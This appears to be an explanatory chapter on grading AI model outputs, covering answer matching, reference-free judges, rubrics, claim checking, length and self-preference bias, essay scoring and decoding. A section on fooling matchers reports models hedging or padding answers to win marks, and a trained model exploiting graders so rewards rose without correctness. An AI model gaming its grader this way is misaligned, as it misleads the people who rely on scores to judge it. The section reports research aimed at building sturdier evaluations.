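The simplest evidence rule is *exact match*. A program compares the reply with a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and gives a mark only if the two strings are the same. If the reference is "carbon dioxide", the reply "CO2" gets no mark. Searching for the reference anywhere in the reply would accept more correct answers, but it would also accept wrong ones such as "nitrogen, not carbon dioxide".

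A list of accepted answers helps if someone keeps it up to date. In the Leiden exams that van Wijk and colleagues studied, software marked the expected answers as right, and a teacher read the rest and added any correct wording to the list. With 338 students, reading the answers took about two minutes per question, plus about half a minute for consulting colleagues.

A program can grade mathematics answers by *rule-based equivalence*. It extracts the final answer, parses it as a mathematical expression and checks whether it equals the reference, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right (precision), but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers (recall). Such rules can fail to match 3 hours with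 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°.

Recall was also lower for stronger models, which can distort a ranking. Suppose model A answers 80% of problems correctly and the program accepts 92% of its right answers, while model B answers 77% correctly and the program accepts 98%. A scores 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6% and B scores 0.77 × 0.98 = 75.5%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

Rule-based checkers miss many correct answers outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that they accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers to general science questions. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared two checkers on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted as correct. The rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a language model trained for the task accepted 78.7%. Lists and strings of text were the hardest to check.

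In *answer matching*, a second language model compares the reply with a reference answer. The model under test receives only the question. The matcher receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, so it doesn't have to solve the problem, only decide whether the reply means the same as the reference. Chandak and colleagues instruct it to accept a paraphrase or a more specific answer ("Labrador" when the reference is "dog"), but only if the reply covers everything in the reference. Numbers must be within 1% of the reference value. The matcher outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

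A *judge without a reference* is given only the question and the reply, so it has to rely on its own knowledge to decide whether the reply is correct. If that knowledge is wrong, it will mark a correct reply as incorrect. The table shows how three of the methods grade invented replies to the Mars question. The judge in the last column wrongly treats nitrogen as the main gas.

| Reply | Exact match with "carbon dioxide" | Answer matching | Mistaken judge, no reference |
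|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Right | Right | Wrong |
| CO2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Carbon dioxide, about 95% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| A greenhouse gas | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nitrogen | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

### Which method agrees with human graders

To test these methods on real replies, Chandak and colleagues graded about 800 model replies by hand for each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Two of them independently compared each reply with the reference, using web search and calculators where necessary. They then measured how closely each automatic method agreed with a human grader on the questions that had passed their filter.

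Simple percentage agreement can mislead. If 70% of replies are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the human 70% of the time and has learned nothing about any reply. The researchers therefore used *Scott's π*, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of replies that the two graders mark as right. For the grader that accepts everything, $p$ = 0.7 and $q$ = 1, so $P_e$ = 0.745 and π = (0.70 − 0.745)/0.255 = −0.18, slightly worse than chance. If both graders accept 70% and agree on 95% of replies, $P_e$ is 0.58 and π is 0.88. With perfect agreement, π is 1. Cohen's kappa is more familiar, but for the same observed agreement it rises as the two graders' overall acceptance rates move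 apart.

The researchers also ran the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A rule-based program replaced the human grader.

| How the answer was obtained and scored | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all options in view | 0.26 |
| Each option shown separately, to accept or reject | 0.43 |
| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
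| Free answer, Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3 appears twice, and the only important difference is that it had the reference answer the second time. Even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better with the reference than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, did without it. However, the 0.97 measures agreement with a program from the same library as one of the checkers in which Huang and colleagues found missed answers.

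The 0.26 for multiple choice means that choosing the right option was weak evidence that Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right answer by itself, not that the letters were marked wrongly. In 85% of the disagreements, the multiple-choice result was the more favourable one. Because the study judged multiple choice against success at free answers, it shows that multiple choice is a poor substitute for free answers, but not that it is a poor measure of whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

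The results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond were similar. Large recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors, the strongest ones accepted a wrong answer. Matching has only recently become this good. As a matcher, Llama 2 7B, from July 2023, did at least as well as multiple choice, but the researchers consider models of that age too poor at the task to rely on.

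The format also affected how the models ranked. Models tuned for conversation, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the matcher did not significantly change the ranking. With Llama 4 Scout, the matcher that agreed best with the human graders, the whole evaluation could cost less than multiple choice.

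### Several right answers, and replies that try to fool the matcher

All of this applies to questions with one right answer. If the question is "Name a gas in the atmosphere of Mars" and the reference is "carbon dioxide", a matcher that follows its instructions will reject "argon", which is also correct. The examiner can list every acceptable answer to a question like this, but some tasks have endless correct answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network that contains a loop. A judge without a reference may do better there, since checking a drawing for a loop is much easier than comparing it with every possible correct drawing. Translations, summaries and computer programs also have many good versions, so long replies to such tasks need a scoring rubric or, for programs, a test of whether they work.

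A test-taker might also word answers to exploit the matcher. To the Mars question, a model could reply "carbon dioxide or nitrogen" to try to get the mark. Khatore and colleagues had two models try three tricks: padding the answer, giving several answers when unsure, and putting the right answer first and a contradictory one later. Four matchers graded the results, and the tricks generally lowered the scores. One model's original answer about the spectrum of lithium said that the wavelengths were one ninth of hydrogen's. The evasive version said they were shorter and hinted at a link with the square of the atomic number, but it never gave the figure.

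Matchers limited to scores of 0 or 1 were harder to fool than those that could give partial marks. On GPQA-Diamond, giving several answers turned a failure into a pass in at most 9.4% of cases with 0-or-1 scoring. With partial marks, it raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases, depending on the models and the type of question. These figures are not quite comparable, because any rise, however small, counted as a success with partial marks. The choice of matcher affected the marks more than the tricks did. Gemma 2 2B gave far higher marks than the other matchers and accepted every reply on some sets of questions, so a small matcher needs a check against human grades before use.

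The tricks in that experiment were fixed in advance. Training can be a much harder test of a grader, because a model rewarded for every accepted answer will drift towards whatever the grader accepts. Huang and colleagues used model-based graders to train another model on mathematics problems. Some of the graders began to accept meaningless patterns in wrong answers, and the rewards rose without a matching rise in correctness. A grader they had specially trained was more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit. High agreement with humans on ordinary answers therefore does not guarantee that a grader will be accurate on answers from a model trained against it.

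### What people score in both formats

People usually score lower on short-answer questions than on multiple choice, but the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. An examiner could also lower scores on the Mars question by refusing to accept "CO2", and that wouldn't improve the test. *Difficulty* is only the share of test-takers who fail. Scores are *reliable* if another set of similar questions would put people in much the same order, and *valid* if they support the intended claim. A test can be hard and reliable but not valid, for example if it measures spelling when it is meant to measure knowledge.

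The best evidence on difficulty comes from Mee and colleagues, who placed their questions in a real examination for American medical students. Each student received two of the questions as multiple choice and two as short answers, chosen at random, and never saw the same question twice. On the 71 usable questions, students got 80% right in multiple choice and 65% right in short answers. Blind guessing explains little of the gap, since on average only about 1% of students chose the least popular wrong option.

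Questions that were hard in one format tended to be hard in the other, but there were many exceptions, and the correlation between the two sets of difficulties was 0.64. Thirteen questions were easier without options, and the researchers found no clear sign that tempting distractors were the reason. One question became extremely hard as a short answer. It asked for the next step in diagnosis, and the right answer was that no further testing was necessary. Students may not have considered that answer without seeing it in a list.

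Removing the options barely improved *discrimination*, the correlation between success on one question and ability as measured by the whole test. The average was 0.18 with options and 0.19 without. Even if the improvement is real, it might occur only because questions are harder without options. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of students who get it right, and it is largest when $p$ is one half. When $p$ falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.23, so the question can better separate strong students from weak ones. A simulation by the researchers suggested that this effect could explain the difference.

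Short answers also took longer, 105 seconds on average against 83. In an hour, a student could answer about 43 multiple-choice questions or 34 short-answer ones. The extra questions matter because reliability increases with length. If a test has reliability $\rho$ and the examiner makes it $n$ times as long with similar questions, the new reliability is

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Mee and colleagues applied this reasoning to an earlier British study in which reliability was 0.69 for multiple choice and 0.73 for short answers. With 28% more questions in the same time, multiple choice would reach a reliability of (1.28 × 0.69)/(1 + 0.28 × 0.69) = 0.74, which would eliminate the advantage of short answers.

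The Dutch experiment by van Wijk and colleagues was more favourable to short answers. They randomly assigned 375 medical students in two courses to take one format first and then the other. The table compares only the first half of each student's test. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when students who do well on some questions also do well on the rest.

| Course and format | Average score | Reliability | Average discrimination |
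|---|---|---|---|
| First year, multiple choice | 71.2% | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| First year, short answer | 57.0% | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Second year, multiple choice | 70.0% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Second year, short answer | 51.6% | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The gain in reliability was large in one course and small in the other. These were practice exams with about 25 questions, and the comparison was per question, not per hour. First-year students who had already seen the multiple-choice version scored 72.3% on the short answers, compared with 57.0% for those who took the short-answer version first. The students had evidently learned some of the answers from the options, so it is better to start without options when giving the same people both formats. A language model does not have this problem if each question is asked in a fresh conversation.

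A newer study found no such gain. In *Comparative analysis of short answer questions and multiple-choice questions in formative assessment*, Ammar, El Naggar and colleagues (2026) gave 178 students in Cairo 20 questions in each format on the same material. The short answers were harder (55% right against 67% for multiple choice), but reliability was 0.83 for short answers and 0.85 for multiple choice, and discrimination did not differ significantly. Only 68% of students got the same pass or fail result on both tests, partly because the pass mark was 50% for both even though the short answers were harder.

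In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) pooled results from six groups with 1,191 participants. Short-answer scores were 0.52 standard deviations lower on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher. Unlike the others, one study found higher scores on short answers, which its investigators had marked by hand. Without that study, short-answer scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.01. This estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because the remaining five groups came from only two studies. Two of those groups were the Leiden courses in the table above.

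The meta-analysis should not settle the question of reliability, because its pooled values for discrimination and reliability have probably been swapped. It gives 1.45 for discrimination and 0.43 for reliability on a transformed scale called Fisher's z, which convert to correlations of 0.90 and 0.41. A discrimination of 0.90 would be extraordinarily high compared with the values of 0.17 to 0.43 in Leiden, and a reliability of 0.41 would be poor, although the article calls it acceptable.

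A score can be reliable and discriminate well within one exam without reflecting the student's wider ability. A second Leiden study, *Identifying academic success and underperformance* (van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2026), examined the link to wider ability in six exams that contained both formats. Among 902 first-year students, short-answer scores were more closely related to the grade average than multiple-choice scores were. When both were included in one statistical model, their standardised weights were 0.63 and 0.36 respectively. The grades came mostly from multiple-choice exams, which should have favoured the multiple-choice scores.

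This is evidence of validity, though for a limited claim. The two formats contained different questions, so the short-answer questions may have been better regardless of format. Short answers were not always significantly better at identifying the weakest or strongest fifth of students. A grade average measures success at medical school, which is not the same as competence with patients.

### What models score in both formats

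The gap for current chatbots is about as large as for the American medical students. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions from BBC News articles in six languages. For the articles from one day in April 2026, they asked the same questions with five options and with none, which gave 850 usable pairs. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the replies. The three graders had the reference answers and all agreed on 94.7% of the replies.

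Blind guessing explains only part of this. A chatbot that knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.2 = 77% with five options, ten points below the actual figure. The options may also have helped in a way specific to news, where sources can give different figures. A BBC article in Hindi put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, while English sources gave 10 to 12%. A chatbot that has found the English figure will give it as a free answer and be marked wrong. If the options include 7% but not its own figure, it has reason to search again. In such cases, the free answer partly tests whether the chatbot found the same source as the examiner.

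The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the order of the six chatbots stayed the same. This is consistent with the changes in ranking that Chandak and colleagues found, because a change of format is more likely to reorder models with similar scores. Some of the 17 models they compared were close, whereas the news chatbots ranged from 69% to 96% in the main multiple-choice test.

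Removing the options can also change the ranking of other models if the conversion makes the questions less clear. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that on one benchmark of questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 87% with options, ahead of Gemma-3, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OV and Phi-3.5, but 30% without them, behind all four. This drop may have more to do with ambiguous questions than with the model's ability to interpret images. On GPQA-Diamond, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a smaller drop for 11 recent models, from 66% to 51% on average and from 91% to 77% for the best.

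Models sometimes do better with free answers than with multiple choice. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both formats, with the same patient, images and clinical question. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed in only one format, ten times in free text and six times in multiple choice. Six of the ten came from a single case about the neck, which all seven models passed in free text but only one passed as multiple choice.

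## Long-form text: scoring what has no single right answer

Answer matching is of little use for a task like "Describe the atmosphere of Mars and explain why the planet is so cold", where two excellent replies may not share a sentence. The test-taker has to pick out the facts that matter (the air is very thin, the Sun is far away), connect them to the cold, weigh them against each other, and leave out the moons and the dust storms, none of which is required to choose B or write "CO2". Bennett, who has written on scoring such tasks automatically, gives two further reasons to prefer them to multiple choice: they are closer to what people do in their studies and at work, and they give more information about how a person's knowledge is structured.

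A long reply can also distract the examiner, since fluent prose and length can both raise the mark of a reply that explains very little. How much they raise it depends on the evidence rule, which sets whether the examiner gives the text one overall mark, marks it against separate criteria, checks its claims one at a time, or compares it with another text.

### One overall mark

In holistic scoring, a reader compares the whole text with a description of each level on a scale, say from 0 to 5, and picks the level that fits best. This is quick, and it lets the reader reward a good argument that nobody foresaw.

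A single number hides the reasons for it. Suppose a reply about Mars is clearly reasoned but gets the second gas wrong. One reader may give it 4 for the reasoning and another 2 for the mistake, and both have followed the rule. More detailed instructions can help. *RubricsTree* (2026), an evaluation of personal health assistants, compared automatic grading by general principles with grading against a detailed tree of criteria. The intraclass correlation with six medical experts, which is 1 when scores agree perfectly, was 0.291 for the principles and 0.876 for the tree. The researchers designed the tree themselves, so independent evaluators might find a smaller gap.

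### A rubric with weighted criteria

A *rubric* in this sense is a list of separate criteria, each worth a number of points. The grader decides only whether the reply meets each criterion. If $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, the usual score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Errors earn negative points. The denominator includes only the positive points, so a perfect reply scores 1. Here is an invented rubric for the Mars task, with two invented replies. Reply A is "Mars has carbon dioxide air, but so little of it that heat escapes easily." Reply B is "The air is mostly carbon dioxide, then oxygen, and Mars is cold because it is farther from the Sun than we are."

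| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names carbon dioxide as the main gas | +2 | Met | Met |
| Explains that such thin air traps little heat | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions the greater distance from the Sun | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Names the wrong gas as the second most common | −4 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

The criterion about thin air is worth more points than the one about distance because this examiner is testing knowledge of atmospheres. Another examiner could reverse the weights, which would narrow the gap between the two replies' scores. In the fourth row, "met" counts against the reply, and graders can easily get this wrong.

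A rubric covers only the errors its writer anticipated. If reply A also included the false claim that the surface of Mars never gets warmer than −50 °C, its score would still be 0.70.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens in medicine. They collected replies from OpenAI's model o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient must not take. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered replies, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. They calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 means the rubric is no better than chance at separating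 the two versions.

The best result was 0.599, on the HealthBench benchmark. A rubric would get about that figure if, say, it scored the original higher in 30% of pairs, scored the altered version higher in 10% and tied on the rest. Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. The result was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered. The errors were planted, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch.

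Criteria that name a specific fact work best. In a separate test with pairs of right and wrong answers, the researchers deleted the fact-checking criteria from the rubrics, and ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding a criterion for each type of error they had planted caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but the grader also often flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended.

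### Checking the claims one by one

In claim-by-claim checking, a program splits the text into single statements, searches for evidence on each, and marks each as supported or unsupported. It doesn't need a list of expected errors. The score is usually the share of supported statements. Reply B states that the main gas is carbon dioxide, that the second is oxygen, and that Mars is cold because it is farther from the Sun. If the search supports the first and third statements, B scores 2/3.

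Farrow and colleagues applied a simplified version of SAFE, an existing checker, to 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The program identified the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubrics had missed. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may be correct, but a checker that flags more than half of ordinary replies can't yet replace a clinician.

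Claim-by-claim checking scores only what the text says, so it misses omissions. A reply that said only "Mars has an atmosphere" would score 100%. Farrow and colleagues had to exclude omissions from this test for the same reason. Shuffling the sentences of a good explanation would also barely change its score. The method therefore measures accuracy but almost nothing about how well the reply organises and weighs its points, which was the reason for asking for a long reply.

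### Choosing the better of two texts

In pairwise preference, the grader reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, without needing a scale or a list of criteria. A model's score is its *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins. Graders may favour whichever reply comes first, so evaluators usually present each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

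However, a win rate only compares replies with each other. If both wrongly say that Mars is mostly nitrogen, one can still win. The grader also decides what "better" means, and can easily judge by length.

### HealthBench and its Japanese successor

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large example of rubric scoring. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same type, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. The grader, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks whether the reply meets it.

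OpenAI checked these verdicts against physicians' using *macro-F1*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Random answers would get about 0.5. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. On the same data, *MeditronFO* (2026) put the physicians' agreement with one another at 0.672. But the check covered only 34 general criteria shared by many conversations, while most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation.

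*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japan and also tested graders on the specific criteria. GPT-5.5 translated each case, then used web search to draft a version that fitted Japanese medicine, citing its sources and without changing the points. One of five specialists reviewed each case. For each item, the specialist could accept the draft, return to the plain translation, rewrite the item or delete it, and could also change the points. Two other physicians then reviewed the result without knowing where each item came from, and approved 93.6% of the criteria. The final set has 1,022 criteria.

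The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, but translation alone would have caused serious errors. In one case from Brazil about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the patient to call 119, the Japanese emergency number. The reply scored 0.51 with the translated rubric, which required Brazilian numbers, and 0.84 with the adapted one. Each of the 18 models answered this case three times, since a model's reply varies from run to run. None of the 54 replies met the translated criterion on emergency calls, and 48 met the adapted one. Yet the overall ranking of the models hardly changed (Kendall's tau was 0.817, where 1 means an identical order), so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

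More than a third of the problems the reviewers corrected came from HealthBench itself. One criterion took away 8 points for good first-aid advice. In another case, one criterion gave 7 points for stopping a medicine and another subtracted 10 for it, probably because different physicians had written them.

While reviewing the criteria, the two physicians also marked one model's reply to each case. They agreed on 75.6% of the items they both marked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. A group that included physicians settled the disagreements, and the researchers compared nine model graders with the settled verdicts. The best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, reached an F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.756 between the two physicians.

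The model's figure measures agreement with a settled verdict, while the physicians' figure measures agreement between two individuals who can both be wrong, so comparing the two doesn't show that the model grades better than a physician. If two physicians each matched the settled verdict 86% of the time and made their errors independently, they would agree with each other only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. By this estimate, the model is about as good as one physician. Its score for a whole case was still off by 0.144 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is too much for judging a single reply, although such errors partly cancel out over 79 cases.

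Experts normally agree only moderately when they score long medical texts. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites MedHELM, a collection of 121 medical tasks, where the intraclass correlation was 0.43 between clinicians and 0.47 between clinicians and a panel of models.

### Grader bias towards length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. A longer summary may contain more of the article, so this result doesn't prove bias on its own.

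To separate the two explanations, *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of themselves, and complete answers with truncated versions. A grader that judges only quality should prefer the complete answer to the truncated one but show no preference for padding. Three of the four graders favoured the padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on an index where 0 means no preference, while Claude slightly favoured the originals (−0.12). All four could still recognise quality, since they preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases.

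The effect of length on scores also depends on the material. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between the two was at most 0.15, and GPT-5 gained nothing from replies two to four times as long as those of the smaller models. By contrast, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

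One remedy is the *length-controlled win rate*, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes. A regression predicts each verdict from the models involved and from the difference in length. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = q_A - q_B + \beta\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where $q$ stands for a model's quality and $\ell$ for the length of its reply. The evaluator then drops the length term and calculates the win rate from the rest. Suppose A wins 74% of the time, which makes the left side 1.05, and length accounts for 0.60 of that. The remaining 0.45 corresponds to a win rate of 61%. If A's replies were longer because they explained more, this correction takes away credit that A had earned. Rubric scores can need a correction as well, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports one that HealthBench Professional applies.

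### Graders that favour their own family

Models also tend to overrate their own replies. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American physicians, and then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared verdicts on the same answer. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer and $J$ is the number of judges, the bias is

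$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight models showed this bias. Part of this gap arises because every judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If all eight moved their own answers up equally, the true shift would be 1.22 × 7/8, or about 1.07 places. The bias remained when the scoring criteria were removed, and revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

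Scoring replies on separate yes-or-no criteria reduces self-preference compared with pairwise choice but does not eliminate it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas or a test that code must pass. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met. On the programming tasks, GPT-5 made this error about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. It was the most accurate judge, with 97% correct verdicts, so the ratio compares two fairly rare errors.

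On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama models showed no such preference. The bias was stronger for negative criteria, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than for accuracy. These figures are approximate because the reference was a majority vote of five models, not of physicians. A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias on the verifiable criteria but did not remove it.

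Impartial graders can still differ in strictness. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma 4 31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. Subtracting a constant cannot correct for both differences, so scores from different graders are not comparable.

### Essays marked by people

*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the American testing organisation ETS (2024), describes the precautions that exam organisations usually take when people mark essays. Markers train on annotated essays and pass a test before they start. A second marker reads a sample of the essays, and supervisors can slip in essays with an agreed mark to check whether markers' standards have drifted.

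A common measure of agreement is *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two marks}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

If the squared difference between two markers' marks averages 0.4, and would average 2.0 if their marks were paired at random, kappa is 0.80. Because the differences are squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

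High agreement between markers does not make one essay a good measure of a person. A pupil who has just read a book about Mars will do better on the Mars task than on one about volcanoes, and every marker will see the same good essay. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the variance in essay marks comes from general ability, 40% from how well the topic suits the person, and 20% from the marker. Two markers' scores for the same essay then correlate at 0.80. With $t$ essays per person and $m$ markers per essay, the reliability of the average mark as a measure of general ability is

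$$\rho = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.4/t + 0.2/(t\,m)}$$

One essay scored by one marker has a reliability of 0.40. Adding a second marker raises this to 0.44, and no number of markers can raise it above 0.50. Adding a second essay instead, with one marker for each, raises reliability to 0.57 for the same amount of marking. Reaching 0.80 takes six essays with one marker each.

Few examinations have time for six essays, and some give great weight to the few they include. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes China's qualifying examination for teachers, where a multiple-choice question is worth two to five points out of 150 and a written task can be worth up to 70, so a handful of long answers can decide more than half of the score.

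Test theorists compare formats by *information*, the reciprocal of the squared standard error. Information from separate questions adds up, so an examiner can compare how much each format provides per minute. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) analysed American Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and history. The written sections took a long time but provided little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections already gave.

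Students could choose some of their written questions, and knowing which ones they had picked was almost as informative as knowing how well they had answered. This makes the expense of marking harder to justify. But information is always about a particular ability. If the statistical model has a single scale for knowledge of history, a talent for historical argument that only the essays measure will look like noise. The result is a good reason not to use essays to measure what multiple choice already measures, but it provides little evidence about the value of essays for anything else.

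### Validity evidence for machine-marked essays

Older essay-scoring programs measure features of the text that experts chose to match the rubric, and combine them in a statistical model that predicts the mark a human would give. A language model can mark an essay from a prompt containing the rubric, but its marks have no connection to human marks unless someone trains it on them, and nobody can trace how it arrived at a particular mark. Casabianca and colleagues therefore ask for more validity evidence for language models than for the older programs.

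Some requirements apply to both. The machine's marks should agree with human marks, at first and in continued monitoring, and experts should read essays at every score level. The marks should correlate moderately with the rest of the test. Examiners should also compare human and machine marks for different groups of test-takers, since a model may have learned from text that represents some groups poorly. Language models also require a record of how the developers wrote the prompt and chose the model, studies of whether an essay gets the same mark when scored again later, and a check of whether the model's written reasoning fits the definition of the capability.

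In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that most people write grading prompts by trial and error. They propose instead deriving each part of the prompt from the student, evidence and task models of evidence-centered design.

For the Mars essay, such a prompt would specify that the mark is for explaining a planet's climate, list the links between thin air, distance and cold that count as evidence, and perhaps include an instruction to ignore spelling and length. The designer also writes down what could defeat the argument, such as marks that change when someone rephrases the prompt or that are less accurate for some groups of pupils, and then tests for it. Xiong and colleagues compared prompts of this kind with established prompting methods on an essay-scoring task and concluded that the framework was useful.

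## How the decoding method changes the text that is scored

A language model produces only probabilities for the next token, and the decoding method turns them into text. A grader marks one text, but the same model might have written a different one on another run. Changing the decoding method can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

### From probabilities to a token

A model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, which can be any number. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the usual conversion into probabilities: raise $e$ to the power of each score and divide by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. *Temperature*, written $T$, divides the scores before this step:

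$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability at a temperature of 1, so values below 1 sharpen the probabilities and values above 1 flatten them.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Sampling*, the random draw, approaches the same result as the temperature falls towards zero.

*Top-k sampling* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and drops the rest. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, write the new probability of a kept token as

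$$\frac{p_i}{p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(k)}}$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the largest probability, $p_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on. *Top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, sets a threshold for the total probability. It keeps the smallest number $m$ of top tokens for which $p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(m)}$ reaches the threshold, so it keeps few tokens when the model is sure of the next word and many when it is not.

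Suppose a model is about to answer the Mars question without answer options, and only four tokens are possible. The table uses invented figures, rounded to two decimals, to show the chance of each token under different decoding methods.

| Method | carbon | nitrogen | oxygen | argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
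| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with threshold 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

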